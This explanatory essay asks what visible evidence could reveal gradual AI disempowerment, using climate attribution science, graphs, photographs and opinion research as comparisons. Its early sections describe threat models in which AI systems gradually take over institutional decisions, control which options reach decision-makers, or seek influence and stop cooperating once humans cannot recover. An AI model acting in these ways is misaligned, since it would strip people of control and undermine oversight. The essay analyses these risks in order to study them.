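# What could serve as visible evidence of AI disempowerment, as extreme weather does for climate change

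## What is gradual disempowerment, and why look for visible signs of it?

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces human work and judgment, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) to describe a future they consider possible. Climate change is also slow, but people can point to floods, heatwaves and a rising line on a graph. Nobody has settled on comparable signs of gradual disempowerment.

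Suppose a government office that decides who receives disability benefits has a backlog, so in the first year it lets an AI system sort incoming claims by urgency. The next year the system also checks medical documents, because it spots forgeries that tired clerks miss. Then it takes over the simple approvals, which claimants are glad to get sooner. A year later the managers notice that officers almost never change the refusals the system drafts, and they stop asking officers to read them. The system then takes over appeals, since it writes clearer reasons than the staff did. Officers retire, and the office has too little work left to justify replacing them. By the eighth year the minister is choosing among three versions of the eligibility rules, all of which the system wrote. Everyone who made one of these decisions could defend it, but the people in the office now decide very little. Because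 the loss was gradual, a journalist would have no single event to report.

Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research institute RAND, describes the same accumulation in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). He says each handover can make perfect sense, while thousands or millions of them add up to "a situation in which no human is really deciding anything". The minister's three versions are an example of what he calls agenda control, influence gained by choosing which options reach the people who decide. Boudreaux thinks this is the subtlest way to lose influence, because people never learn which options the AI left out.

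### Why people would lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why large institutions have served people at all. Voting and consumer choice are obvious reasons, but economies, states and cultures have also needed people in order to function. An employer who needs workers has to pay them, and their spending steers what other firms produce. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Culture also needed people, because until recently only they could write songs and pass on stories.

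AI can remove that need, and competition gives institutions a reason to let it. A financial firm whose AI trades better than human traders takes business from its rivals until they adopt one too. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which the first adopters see this as success. Problems appear later in the scenario, when a corporate board overrules its AI's advice and the share price falls, or when officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change them.

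None of this requires an AI to disobey. The system in the benefits office did what its managers asked every year. Kulveit and his co-authors think the danger would remain even if engineers solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people set for them.

*Position*, the version of the paper for a 2025 machine-learning conference, describes how losses in one domain contribute to losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence legislators and public opinion, and friendlier laws let them replace more people. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent citizens whose labor no longer funds it. If AI also gives that state more power over what people read and believe, citizens will find it harder to organize against the change. A government that wanted to protect human jobs would have to oppose the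 companies whose taxes fund it.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues use the term, people command a shrinking share of an economy that may still be making them richer. In absolute disempowerment, they lose the means to meet their own needs. Duvenaud expects the relative form to come first and perhaps last a long time, with goods and services getting cheaper and people living comfortably while the machine economy keeps growing. In his account, hardship begins when a basic resource such as land or energy runs short, and the land that houses a family could support many machines instead. If he is right about the order, material hardship, which is the easiest harm to photograph, would come last.

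Wiblin raised the natural objection that people would own the machines, so the profits would flow back to them. Duvenaud answered with the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who held the land and the political connections but still mostly missed out on the new wealth. The example is better evidence that owners can fall behind others than that they would become much poorer in absolute terms, because by his own account the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer. He concedes that he has no decisive argument against people collecting a small rent forever, but he worries about how secure that rent would be when the people collecting it produce nothing and make no decisions.

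Even a large transfer of authority can be reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count disempowerment as permanent only when people have also lost any realistic means of restoring their influence. The benefits office could still hire and train new officers in its ninth year. It might be unable to take back control if nobody remained who knew how to judge a claim, or if so many other agencies depended on the system that removing it would stop their work. Boudreaux gives both of these reasons and adds that AI systems that held control would have to agree to return it.

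Estimates of how likely this is rest on personal judgment. Duvenaud gives a 70 to 80 percent chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100, though that figure also covers faster kinds of takeover. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain and lists reasons for doubt, including that advanced AI might help people manage the transition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. How much control people have now is also uncertain. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that human control over states is already very weak in many ways, so an unresponsive government is not by itself evidence of AI's effects.

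### The slow story and the sudden one

In the better-known story of AI catastrophe, a powerful system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was early to describe the slower alternative, in *What failure looks like* (2019), and Kulveit and colleagues credit him for it.

Christiano argues that machine learning helps most with goals that can be scored quickly, because it tries a huge number of strategies and keeps the ones that score well. Reported crime, for example, is easier to measure than actual crime, and a police force can lower it by suppressing complaints without preventing any crime. In his account, people notice such gaps for a while and correct the targets. As the systems grow more complex, this work becomes too hard for human reasoning and passes to machines that are also optimized for a score.

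Christiano expected people to be getting richer while this happened, and well-informed people to disagree in good faith about whether things were going well. There might never be a moment when everyone recognized that things were going badly. He also noted that the appearance of prosperity is one of the easily measured goals. Such a society could not rely on its own statistics to detect the problem, because its machines would be good at improving those statistics.

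The second half of *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that seek influence for their own ends. They make themselves useful while they are weak, and stop cooperating once people could no longer recover from a wave of failures. Kulveit and his co-authors do not need to assume that AI systems seek influence. But Christiano's concern about warning signs also applies to gradual disempowerment. He thought that people might not muster a response until they had a clear warning shot, and that if they dealt well with small failures, they might never get a medium-sized one.

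The two scenarios can also both happen. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud said he thinks the most likely future is some gradual disempowerment, followed by a failure of alignment or a much faster takeover.

### Measures, signs and symbols

Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to detect gradual disempowerment while people can still act. For the economy, they propose tracking labor share (the part of income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital), AI's share of gross domestic product as its own category, and the fraction of corporate decisions that AI makes. For the state, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, since people can hardly influence laws they cannot understand. They also want researchers to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. The 2026 paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*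 takes up these priorities and adds that gradual disempowerment still lacks a clear formal definition.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, attempt to measure the erosion of human decision-making. They found no widely accepted metric for it, and they built three from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whenever they agree. It is minimal if losing any one member would take away that power. The three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and the mix of humans and AI systems in them.

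For example, on a panel of five benefits officers that decides by majority, any three can settle a case. That gives ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten consists entirely of people. If they take a third seat, none does, and the three AI systems can settle every case among themselves. The end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. Counting seats would miss an AI that has no vote but picks the cases that the panel sees. Moon and Boudreaux treat agenda control as a separate pathway.

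Others have started on simpler tools. *Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard for indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. Duvenaud mentioned an attempt at a Gradual Disempowerment Index by a group that includes his co-author Deger Turan, head of the forecasting platform Metaculus. He acknowledged the difficulty. To show that a group has lost influence, a researcher has to define what the group wants and estimate what would have happened without the suspected cause. Climate scientists can simulate a world without greenhouse warming to estimate how much more likely warming has made a given heatwave, but no one has a comparable simulation of a government without AI. Figures on AI use do not fill this gap because, as *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, many of them combine uses that strengthen people with uses that weaken them.

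Suppose that one of these efforts succeeded. The public might still not notice, since few people follow the composition of minimal coalitions. It helps to keep three words apart here:

- A **measure** tracks the process. Labor share would be one, if economists could show that it falls as people lose influence.
- A **sign** lets a person without training see the process, in an event, a number or an image. If a claimant at the imagined office asked why she had lost her benefit and no employee could tell her, her case might become one.
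- A **symbol** stands for the process and is no evidence of it. RAND illustrated its interview with Boudreaux with a photograph of a child playing Chinese chess against a humanoid robot in Fuzhou, China. Readers can guess the subject from the picture, but nobody in it is losing influence over anything.

A measure can become a sign if enough people learn to read it, as many have with the graph of global temperature. Repeating a symbol such as the child and the robot cannot make it a sign, because it would look the same if people had kept all their influence.

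### What a sign could do, and how it could mislead

People and governments respond to what they can see. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) builds a scenario on that premise. Governments turn to emergency relief whenever part of the economy visibly collapses, while the slow erosion of people's economic role goes unaddressed. The scenario is imagined and proves nothing about the present, but it shows that a visible sign would be useful for drawing attention to the erosion before the collapse.

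Gradual disempowerment could use more attention. In October 2026, an American news network was still introducing it to readers under the headline *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. The people closest to the change can't be relied on to raise the alarm, because to them it may feel like relief. Boudreaux told RAND that he sometimes treats convenience as a warning, and that the smoother it feels to accept a recommendation, the more he suspects a problem. That is a useful private habit, but it produces no evidence that other people can see.

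Looking for a visible sign may still be a mistake. When Christiano published *What failure looks like*, one reader commented that a vivid story about a single risk could lead people to think it was the main or only danger. Another complained that the wording had misled a Vox journalist into believing the scenarios involved no robot armies, when nothing in them ruled such armies out. A photograph or a single shocking incident may be even easier to misread, because it has less room for qualifications than a careful written argument.

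A dramatic failure could also draw attention to the wrong thing. If the benefits system refused ten thousand valid claims, engineers could repair the fault and the public could reasonably conclude that the problem was over, while the office went on handing over decisions as before. People who had learned to watch for such failures would see nothing worrying in the office as first described, which went eight years without a scandal.

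## How did disasters, graphs and photographs become evidence of climate change?

Climate scientists could not always compare a flood or a heatwave with a simulated world without warming. In January 2003, the Thames had flooded to within about 30 centimeters of the kitchen door of Myles Allen, a climate scientist at the University of Oxford, and was still rising. On the radio, a representative of the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, said that warming might make such floods more frequent but that nobody could attribute this one to past emissions. Most scientists agreed, because so many other things affect the weather on a given day. In *Liability for climate change*, Allen (2003) asked whether attributing a single event was impossible in principle or only with the knowledge of the time.

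He had an answer within two years, from a study of a heatwave that he helped to carry out.

### Tying a disaster to warming

Researchers became able to link individual disasters to climate change when they stopped asking whether warming had caused an event and started asking how much it had changed the risk of such an event, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Can Now Blame Individual Natural Disasters on Climate Change*. They call this method event attribution. *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) describes how a leading group carries it out.

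The researchers first define the event as a measured quantity, such as the highest three-day average temperature over a region. They set a threshold at the value just observed and study every event that reaches it, because the exact weather of one week will never recur. The definition affects the result. Averaging over a continent and a whole summer makes the warming trend easier to distinguish from natural variation, but in 2003 people died in cities during the ten hottest days. A definition closer to the harm is more useful but harder to model.

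Next they estimate the probability of such an event in today's climate, p1. They fit a statistical curve for rare extremes to weather records that go back at least to the 1950s, and they also run climate models many times with present levels of greenhouse gases, counting how often the threshold is crossed. Then they estimate the probability without human emissions, p0, by running the models again with those emissions removed, or by using the climate of the late nineteenth century as a stand-in. This second world is the counterfactual, the comparison case in which the suspected cause is absent. Two formulas compare the results:

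RR = p1 / p0

FAR = 1 − p0 / p1 = 1 − 1 / RR

RR is the risk ratio, which Philip and colleagues prefer to call the probability ratio. FAR is the fraction of attributable risk, the share of today's risk that would not exist without the emissions.

Suppose a certain kind of heatwave would have a 1 percent chance of happening in any year without emissions and has a 5 percent chance now. The risk ratio is 5 / 1 = 5, and the fraction of attributable risk is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Over a century, today's climate would bring five of these heatwaves on average instead of one, so four of the five would be extra, though nobody could tell which four.

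The 0.8 in this example is the share of the event's likelihood attributed to warming, not the share of its heat. The heatwave that struck southeastern Australia in January 2026 had the same risk ratio, five. Warming had added 1.6°C to temperatures that passed 40°C in major cities, according to Down To Earth's *Australia’s January heatwave was ‘five times more likely’ due to climate change* (2026). A small rise in all temperatures can make a rare extreme much more common.

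Scientists themselves have been confused by this. After a heatwave in Russia in 2010, one team concluded that natural variation was mainly responsible and another that human-caused warming was a major factor. Allen, his Oxford colleague Friederike Otto and others showed in 2012 that both could be right, because the first team had asked how much hotter warming made the heatwave and the second how much more likely.

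The same arithmetic would work for wrongful refusals at the imagined benefits office if somebody knew p0. Records from before the office adopted the AI system could provide a rough value, as nineteenth-century records do for the climate. But the office's rules, staff and claimants would also have changed since then.

### From one heatwave to a rapid service

The first event scientists studied in this way was the European heatwave of 2003, which killed tens of thousands of people. In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) chose a threshold for the average summer temperature over a large part of the continent. The threshold was 1.6°C above the 1961 to 1990 average, and 2003 was the only year since 1851 that had exceeded it. They used a Met Office climate model to estimate the chance of exceeding it with and without human influence.

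Stott and his co-authors put their best estimate of the fraction of attributable risk at 0.75, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 4. They were more than 90 percent confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk, and this more cautious statement became the famous one. IPCC (2007), the assessment by the United Nations' climate science panel, reported that the result covered only a continental average over a whole season and assumed that summers had not also become more variable as they warmed.

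A journal article can take a year or more to appear, and by then most people have stopped thinking about the disaster. Otto and other researchers set up World Weather Attribution in 2015 to publish results within days or weeks. The group began work during a heatwave in Paris that summer. Its paper *Pathways and Pitfalls in extreme event attribution* reports that the calculation everyone had concentrated on turned out to be one of eight steps. The others include deciding which events to study, checking whether the models can reproduce them, and asking why people were exposed to the hazard.

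The group's study of the heatwave of June 2026 came out on June 26, eight days after the heat began and before it had ended, so the researchers had to use forecasts for the remaining days. They looked at the three hottest days and nights over the worst-affected part of western Europe. The summers of 1976 and 2003, which had brought extreme heat to Europe, served as the comparison. In World Weather Attribution's *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026), they estimate the following:

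| | Climate of June 1976 | Climate of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| How much cooler the days would have been | 3.5°C | 2°C |
| How much cooler the nights would have been | 2.4°C | 1.3°C |
| Chance of such hot days | virtually none | about a tenth of today's |
| Chance of such hot nights | virtually none | less than a hundredth of today's |

Many Europeans remember the summer of 2003, and some remember 1976, so they could compare the numbers with their own experience. That probably makes the result easier to grasp than a comparison with the nineteenth century would. But the comparison leaves out some of the warming from emissions, which had already begun by 1976.

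News coverage simplified the findings further. In *Europe's extreme heat would be impossible without climate change, scientists say*, an Associated Press report, St. John (2026) wrote that the heat was 200 times more likely than 20 years ago. That is in line with the estimate for nighttime heat, but daytime heat was only about ten times more likely. A reader who saw only the larger number would correctly conclude that daytime heat had become more likely, but would greatly overestimate the increase.

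Degrees and ratios convey little about the people a disaster harms. World Weather Attribution has usually avoided attributing deaths, because the number of people a heatwave kills depends on preparation as well as temperature. In Paris and Barcelona, excess deaths from heat more than halved after officials introduced heat plans. Other researchers have attributed deaths. *Q&A* (Tandon, 2024), published by the climate news site Carbon Brief, describes a later study of the 2003 heatwave that attributed 64 of an estimated 315 heat deaths in London to climate change. In July 2025 researchers published the first rapid study of this kind, on a heatwave that had just struck 12 European cities. They estimated that 1.3°C of global warming had made the heatwave 1 to 4°C hotter (Euronews, 2025). They then used the known relationship between temperature and mortality to estimate that the heatwave killed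 roughly 2,300 people, about 1,500 of them because of the extra heat. The 1,500 is a statistical estimate, like the four extra heatwaves in the worked example, so no one can tell which of the people who died were among them.

### Objections to rapid attribution

A group that studies only the disasters people are talking about will end up with a skewed sample. Patrick Brown argues in the Breakthrough Institute's *Do Climate Attribution Studies Tell the Full Story?* that a series of selection effects biases the body of attribution studies. Philip and colleagues concede much of this. They note that even under a neutral rule for choosing events, researchers get fewer chances to study extremes that warming has made rarer, and that scientists often seem to pick events because they expect a positive result.

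World Weather Attribution replies that it chooses events by the harm they do, regardless of the result it expects. In 2025 an event qualified if, for example, it killed more than 100 people, affected more than a million or led to an official declaration of disaster. *Climate change made extreme weather more likely in 2025*, from the Macedonian news agency MIA, reports that 157 events qualified and that the team examined 22 of them. The team found that climate change had made 17 worse or more likely, and could not reach a conclusion about the other five, all of them extreme rainfall. The group also publishes its results when it finds that climate change played little or no role. It traced São Paulo's water shortage of 2014 and 2015 mainly to population growth and rising water use per person, and Madagascar's food crisis in 2021 mainly to poverty, poor infrastructure and dependence on rain-fed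 farming.

These replies support the individual results better than they support any total. Seventeen out of 22 does not mean that warming worsened 77 percent of the year's disasters, because the 22 were not chosen at random. The collection is also skewed toward richer countries. The Met Office's *The science of linking climate change to extreme weather events* notes that developing countries often lack the tools and training for such studies.

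Rapid studies also have their own statistical problem, which Miralles and Davison examine in *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution*. Researchers start these studies because an extreme event has just happened. Including that event in the data makes such events look more common than they are, while leaving it out makes them look too rare. Statisticians can correct for this, but only if their analysis accounts for the fact that the event prompted the study.

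The models are another weakness, and a serious one for some hazards. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) summarizes a review by an American expert committee. The committee is most confident in findings about extreme heat, extreme cold and large-scale heavy rain, and least confident in findings about thunderstorms and tornadoes, which are too small for most global models to simulate. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, adds that confidence is still low for any specific hurricane or wildfire. So the method works best on heat, which is hard to photograph. Fortune illustrated St. John's article on the June 2026 heatwave with a picture of people cooling off in the Trocadéro fountains in Paris. A tornado makes a far more alarming picture, but scientists can say much less about warming's role in it.

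Scientists respond by testing each model against real weather and discarding those that fail. World Weather Attribution requires at least two models to pass, and sometimes gives up on an analysis. For the storms that hit Europe in January 2018, the models showed a small increase in probability while the observations showed a large decrease, perhaps because new buildings and trees had slowed the wind near the ground. Models can also show too little change. In northwestern Europe they simulate a much weaker trend in heatwaves than thermometers have recorded, so the group can give only a lower bound there. Imperial College London's *Climate change increases heat health risks from 2026’s May and June heatwaves* (2026) contains a similar gap. In the models alone, human-caused warming made such hot nights three to seven times more likely, but across all the datasets they would have been essentially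 impossible without it.

Rapid studies also reach the public before other scientists have reviewed them. The group responds that its method has passed peer review, and it often submits full papers later. This defense is reasonable for heatwaves, which the group has analyzed many times, but weaker for hazards it hasn't studied before. The National Academies committee recommended periodic peer review of such programs, particularly to find gaps in the types of event they rarely study.

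The charge of advocacy is harder to settle, because lawsuits were part of the idea from the start. In his 2003 article on liability, Allen reasoned that if emissions have made a flood ten times more likely, and the flood happens, then 90 percent of the damage can be attributed to them (by the same formula, 1 − 1/10 = 0.9). Researchers later did this calculation for Hurricane Harvey, which struck Texas in 2017. They multiplied about $90 billion of damage by a fraction of roughly three-quarters and attributed $67 billion to climate change. Critics objected that the method treats a storm just below the chosen threshold as if it would have done no damage. Some of the researchers behind the Harvey estimate later advised caution, because the fraction describes a class of events and is not generally suited to dividing up the damage from a single one.

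Plaintiffs are using attribution studies anyway. One wrongful-death suit seeks damages from ExxonMobil, Shell and other companies over the heatwave that killed more than 1,400 people in the Pacific Northwest in 2021. Roger Pielke Jr., of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, called the National Academies review "institutionalized stealth advocacy in support of climate litigation". Alice Hill, a former federal prosecutor who worked on climate policy under President Obama, replied that such attacks are meant to keep the science out of court and shield fossil fuel companies from liability.

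Neither motive shows whether a probability is correct. Other scientists can check that with the technical reports, which World Weather Attribution says contain enough detail to reproduce each result. But the group does mix policy with its science. Its list of main findings on the June 2026 heatwave ends with a call for a rapid phase-out of fossil fuels, which a risk ratio cannot justify on its own. The group is more persuasive when it defends working in public, arguing that people ask about climate change after every disaster and that others will answer if scientists do not.

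### Three graphs

A graph of thermometer readings can show that the world is warming, and no single storm can invalidate it, but most people do not read scientific graphs. Three such graphs still reached a wide audience.

In 1958 the American chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide at an observatory on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii far from cities and forests. His first readings were around 313 parts per million. In May 2025 the monthly average passed 430. The graph of these readings, called the Keeling curve, climbs over the years. It also zigzags within each year, because northern plants take up carbon dioxide as they grow in summer and release it as they decay. The curve needs almost no statistics, since each point is just the amount of carbon dioxide in clean air. But it does not show temperature or where the gas came from. Chemists trace the source by comparing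 types of carbon atom. Coal and oil are so old that they have lost their radioactive carbon, so burning them lowers its share in the air.

The "hockey stick" graph of Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes plots temperature in the Northern Hemisphere. In 1998 they published a version that went back to 1400, and a year later one that went back to 1000. For the centuries before thermometers, they used tree rings, ice cores, corals and other natural records, which they calibrated against modern temperatures. The long, slightly falling line before 1900 is the handle, and the steep rise afterwards is the blade. A gray band around the line shows the uncertainty, which is larger further back in time because there are fewer records. The press often left out this band when reproducing the graph.

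The graph featured prominently in the IPCC's 2001 report and drew criticism. Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian who had worked in the mining industry, and the economist Ross McKitrick argued that the statistical procedure behind it tended to produce a hockey-stick shape whatever the data. In 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council agreed that the procedure had this flaw but found that it had made little difference to the result. The panel had high confidence that the late twentieth century was the warmest period in 400 years, and less confidence about earlier centuries. Other teams have since used more records and different methods and found much the same shape.

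In 2018, Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, introduced the warming stripes, an easy-to-read temperature graph with no axes, numbers or dates. Each vertical stripe is one year, blue if it was cooler than a reference period and red if it was warmer. The global version runs from pale and dark blues on the left to deep reds on the right. A football club has worn it on its sleeves. Viewers can't tell from it how many degrees the world has warmed or how uncertain the early temperatures are. Comparing the versions for different countries can also mislead, because the color scale adjusts to how much the temperature usually varies in each place, so the same dark red can stand for different amounts of warming.

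Keeling produced a measure, and Hawkins redesigned an existing measure as a sign. He could do this because meteorologists had been recording temperatures for more than 150 years. A designer who wanted to make similar stripes for human influence over institutions would have no such record to use.

None of the three graphs shows what caused the warming. In 1990 the IPCC said that scientists could not yet attribute even a large part of it to greenhouse gases. They then looked for "fingerprints", patterns that one cause would produce and another would not. A brighter sun should warm both the upper and lower atmosphere, but greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, which is the pattern instruments have recorded. By 2001 the IPCC reported that studies consistently found evidence of human influence. These studies made the blade of the hockey stick evidence about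 emissions as well as temperature.

### Glaciers and a starving bear

Photographs can show a glacier's retreat when they are taken from the same spot years apart. William Field photographed Muir Glacier in Alaska in August 1941, and Bruce Molnia of the US Geological Survey returned to the same spot in August 2004. Ice fills Field's picture. Molnia's shows open water and plants growing on the slopes, because the glacier had retreated more than 12 kilometers. The older picture shows viewers what used to be there, so they don't have to imagine it or rely on memory. Because both pictures were taken in August, the difference can't be dismissed as a change between winter and summer.

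A pair of photographs like this is strong evidence that ice has gone, but much weaker evidence of the cause. The glaciers around Muir were already retreating in the late eighteenth century, when industrial emissions were tiny. Glaciers that end in the sea can also retreat quickly for reasons other than warming, once the front is no longer firmly grounded on the seabed. Photographers also choose which glaciers to show, and one that has hardly moved makes a less striking comparison.

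Glaciologists use the same method as scientists who study heatwaves to work out how much ice loss people have caused. In 2014, Ben Marzeion and colleagues simulated the world's glaciers with and without human influence. They attributed only about a quarter of the ice lost between 1851 and 2010 to people, with a wide margin of error, but about two-thirds of the loss between 1991 and 2010. Part of the change in many old pairs of photographs is therefore natural, and pairs with a more recent first picture are better evidence of human influence. Scientists have also studied single episodes of ice loss. Tandon describes a 2020 study that found climate change had made an extreme loss of ice in New Zealand's Southern Alps in 2018 at least ten times more likely.

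The polar bear became the best-known animal of climate change because it depends on sea ice. Bears hunt seals from the ice, so a longer ice-free season means a longer fast. In 2006 the cover of *Time* magazine showed a bear on a shrinking floe. A bear on a floe is an ordinary sight in the Arctic, though, and the picture was a symbol that readers understood because they already knew that warming was melting the ice.

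In August 2017 the photographers Paul Nicklen and Cristina Mittermeier, founders of the conservation group SeaLegacy, filmed an emaciated polar bear dragging itself over bare ground in the Canadian Arctic. That December *National Geographic* published a version with the caption "This is what climate change looks like". Mittermeier later estimated that the footage had reached 2.5 billion people. Biologists soon pointed out that nobody had examined the bear, and that old, sick and injured bears have always starved. The Arctic biologist Jeff Higdon suggested that this one might have had cancer, and said that the coast there normally has no ice in summer.

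*National Geographic* conceded in 2018 that it had gone too far in drawing a definite connection between climate change and this bear. Mittermeier wrote that she could not say why the bear was starving, and that she and Nicklen had wanted to show what a future of starving bears would look like. The correction reached far fewer people than the film. It also gave people who doubted climate change a real error to point to, although the error concerned one animal and did not affect the evidence about sea ice.

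To connect starvation with warming, a biologist has to study a whole population over many years, just as Stott and his colleagues studied a class of summers instead of a single one. Researchers have done this in western Hudson Bay, where the ice now melts earlier than it did in the 1980s. After an early melt, polar bears come ashore thinner and raise fewer cubs. The population fell from about 1,200 in the 1980s to an estimated 618 in 2021, though some of the most recent drop may be due to bears moving to neighboring areas.

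## Did that evidence change what people think about climate change?

Researchers have tested many times whether extreme weather, such as floods and heatwaves, changes what people think about climate change. When they find any change, it is usually small and often gone within months.

### Living through extreme weather and blaming the climate for it

Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, combined a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries with a model of where extreme weather strikes. They estimated the share of each country's people who faced each of seven hazards in an average year over the past few decades. Respondents rated their support for five climate policies, such as protecting forests and raising taxes on fossil fuels. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how much climate change had increased the impact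 of heatwaves, floods and other extremes in their own country.

For five of the seven hazards, people in more exposed countries were no more supportive of climate policy than people elsewhere. Support was higher in countries with more wildfires and lower in countries with more heavy rain, but both patterns disappeared when the researchers adjusted for land area and general belief in climate change. The belief that climate change had made the weather worse predicted support, even after the same adjustments.

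Cologna and colleagues measured exposure crudely. Their survey was anonymous, so they knew only which country each person lived in, and a respondent from a flood-prone country may never have seen a flood. Almost every country has heatwaves and heavy rain, which leaves little difference between countries to compare.

The finding about belief is a correlation, so it doesn't show what causes what. Learning that warming worsened a flood may lead people to support climate policy, but people who already support climate policy may also be quicker to blame a flood on warming. Trust in scientists could lead people to both opinions. Cologna and colleagues acknowledge that the causation may be reversed, and they call for studies that follow the same people over time.

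An experiment can partly answer this question, because the researchers decide who hears about the link between climate change and extreme weather. Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues (2026, *Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather*) randomly assigned 10,813 adults in India, Britain and the United States to read one of six short texts. One was about cheetahs. Another described the dangers of heatwaves and floods without mentioning climate change. The other four added one sentence, attributed to scientists, on how much more likely climate change had made either heatwaves or floods in 2023. Some gave the increase as "at least 3 times" and others as the equivalent "at least 200%".

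All four versions raised the share of people who thought climate change had made the year's extreme weather a lot or extremely more likely, by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points compared with the cheetah group. Support for government action barely changed. The heatwave messages raised it by 0.03 standard deviations, mostly because of the British participants, and the flood messages had no detectable effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, and social scientists usually call an effect of 0.2 small.) Only 3.2 percent of participants clicked through to World Weather Attribution's website, and none of the messages made them more likely to.

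This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win support for climate policy by explaining the link. Years of news coverage could still have a larger effect, since these participants read only one sentence and answered in the same sitting. About two-thirds of them already believed in the link, which left less room for change.

### Surveys before and after a disaster

*How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers, 52 of them about the United States, on how people's own experiences affect their opinions about climate change. It found mixed evidence and concluded that any effect of temperature on opinion is likely to be small.

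The answer depends partly on who reports the weather. In 32 of the papers, people described their own experience, and in 27 of those, that experience was associated with belief in climate change or concern about it. Polls still show this pattern. EPIC's *2025 Poll Americans' Attitudes and Actions on Climate Change* (2025), from an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reports that about nine in ten Americans who had experienced extreme weather thought climate change had contributed to it. But several studies in the review show that people who already worry about warming are more likely to think they have experienced it. So the opinion may come first and affect how people remember the weather.

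Weather records avoid that problem. The largest American study in the review, with 348,500 survey responses from 1999 to 2017, found that people worried slightly more about climate change when their state had a warmer year. The few studies that tracked changes in opinion alongside local temperatures mostly found little or no effect. Howe and colleagues point out that if weather influenced Americans' climate opinions as strongly as party affiliation does, researchers would probably have noticed by now. None of the studies they reviewed measured what people did, only what they said or intended to do.

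Weather records also have a weakness, because researchers have to decide which weather counts as extreme. Quoß and Rudolph (2026), in *How to Prove Anything with the Weather*, describe at least 280 plausible definitions. They matched a survey of almost 3,000 Swiss residents, interviewed in early 2018 and again in late 2019, to the daily weather at each person's home. Two record-breaking summers fell between the interviews. They ran the same analysis 34 times, each time with a different definition taken from earlier research. Thirty-one analyses found no significant effect on support for stricter climate policy, two found a small increase, and one found a small decrease.

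A researcher who had tried only one definition could have reported any of the three results. Most published studies report that extreme weather raises concern, and Quoß and Rudolph suspect this is partly because researchers and journals prefer to publish the expected finding. They also found that people who had more extreme weather at home did not perceive the weather as more extreme than other people did. In *Experiencing Climate Change*, Gärtner and Schoen (2021) followed up to 18,010 German voters from 2016 to 2019 and also found no sustained effect of unusual local weather.

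A hurricane is much harder to overlook than a hot month. For *In the Eye of the Storm*, Arias and Blair (2024) were surveying about 250 people a week in Florida, Louisiana, Texas and North Carolina when Hurricane Ian struck Florida on September 28, 2022. They had timed the survey for hurricane season because they expected a storm to hit while it was running. Using 2,563 responses, they compared the change in opinion in counties Ian hit with the change in counties it missed. This comparison removes differences between the counties that existed before the storm.

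Hurricane Ian changed some people's minds about climate change. For each standard deviation of exposure to the storm, the share of people who accepted that humans cause climate change rose by 6.3 percentage points, and so did the share who would accept higher taxes to address it. Arias and Blair found these effects in both parties. But when they surveyed another 715 people in the same states in March 2023, less than six months after the storm, they found no effect. The second survey was smaller, so they could have missed a small effect.

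Hurricane Helene, which killed more than 250 people in September 2024, had no such effect even at first. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg had surveyed 1,155 Americans a month earlier and questioned them again immediately afterwards. The respondents' views on climate change, worry about extreme weather and voting intentions had not changed, according to *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene*. Political party predicted how people meant to vote far better than whether the hurricane had hit their area did.

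The researchers suggest that the result may be explained by news coverage, which focused on how politicians and agencies handled the crisis. Only 3 percent of national television segments about Helene mentioned climate change, according to *National TV news largely failed to connect Hurricane Helene to climate change* by Media Matters, a progressive watchdog group. World Weather Attribution studied the storm and found that warming had made such heavy rainfall up to 70 percent more likely, as Feinstein International Center's *Leah Poole and Carolyn Van Sant address climate change and Hurricane Helene* reports. A viewer who relied on television would probably not have known that scientists could connect the storm with warming. Nobody tested whether more coverage would have changed opinion, and the experiment with one-sentence messages gives little reason for optimism.

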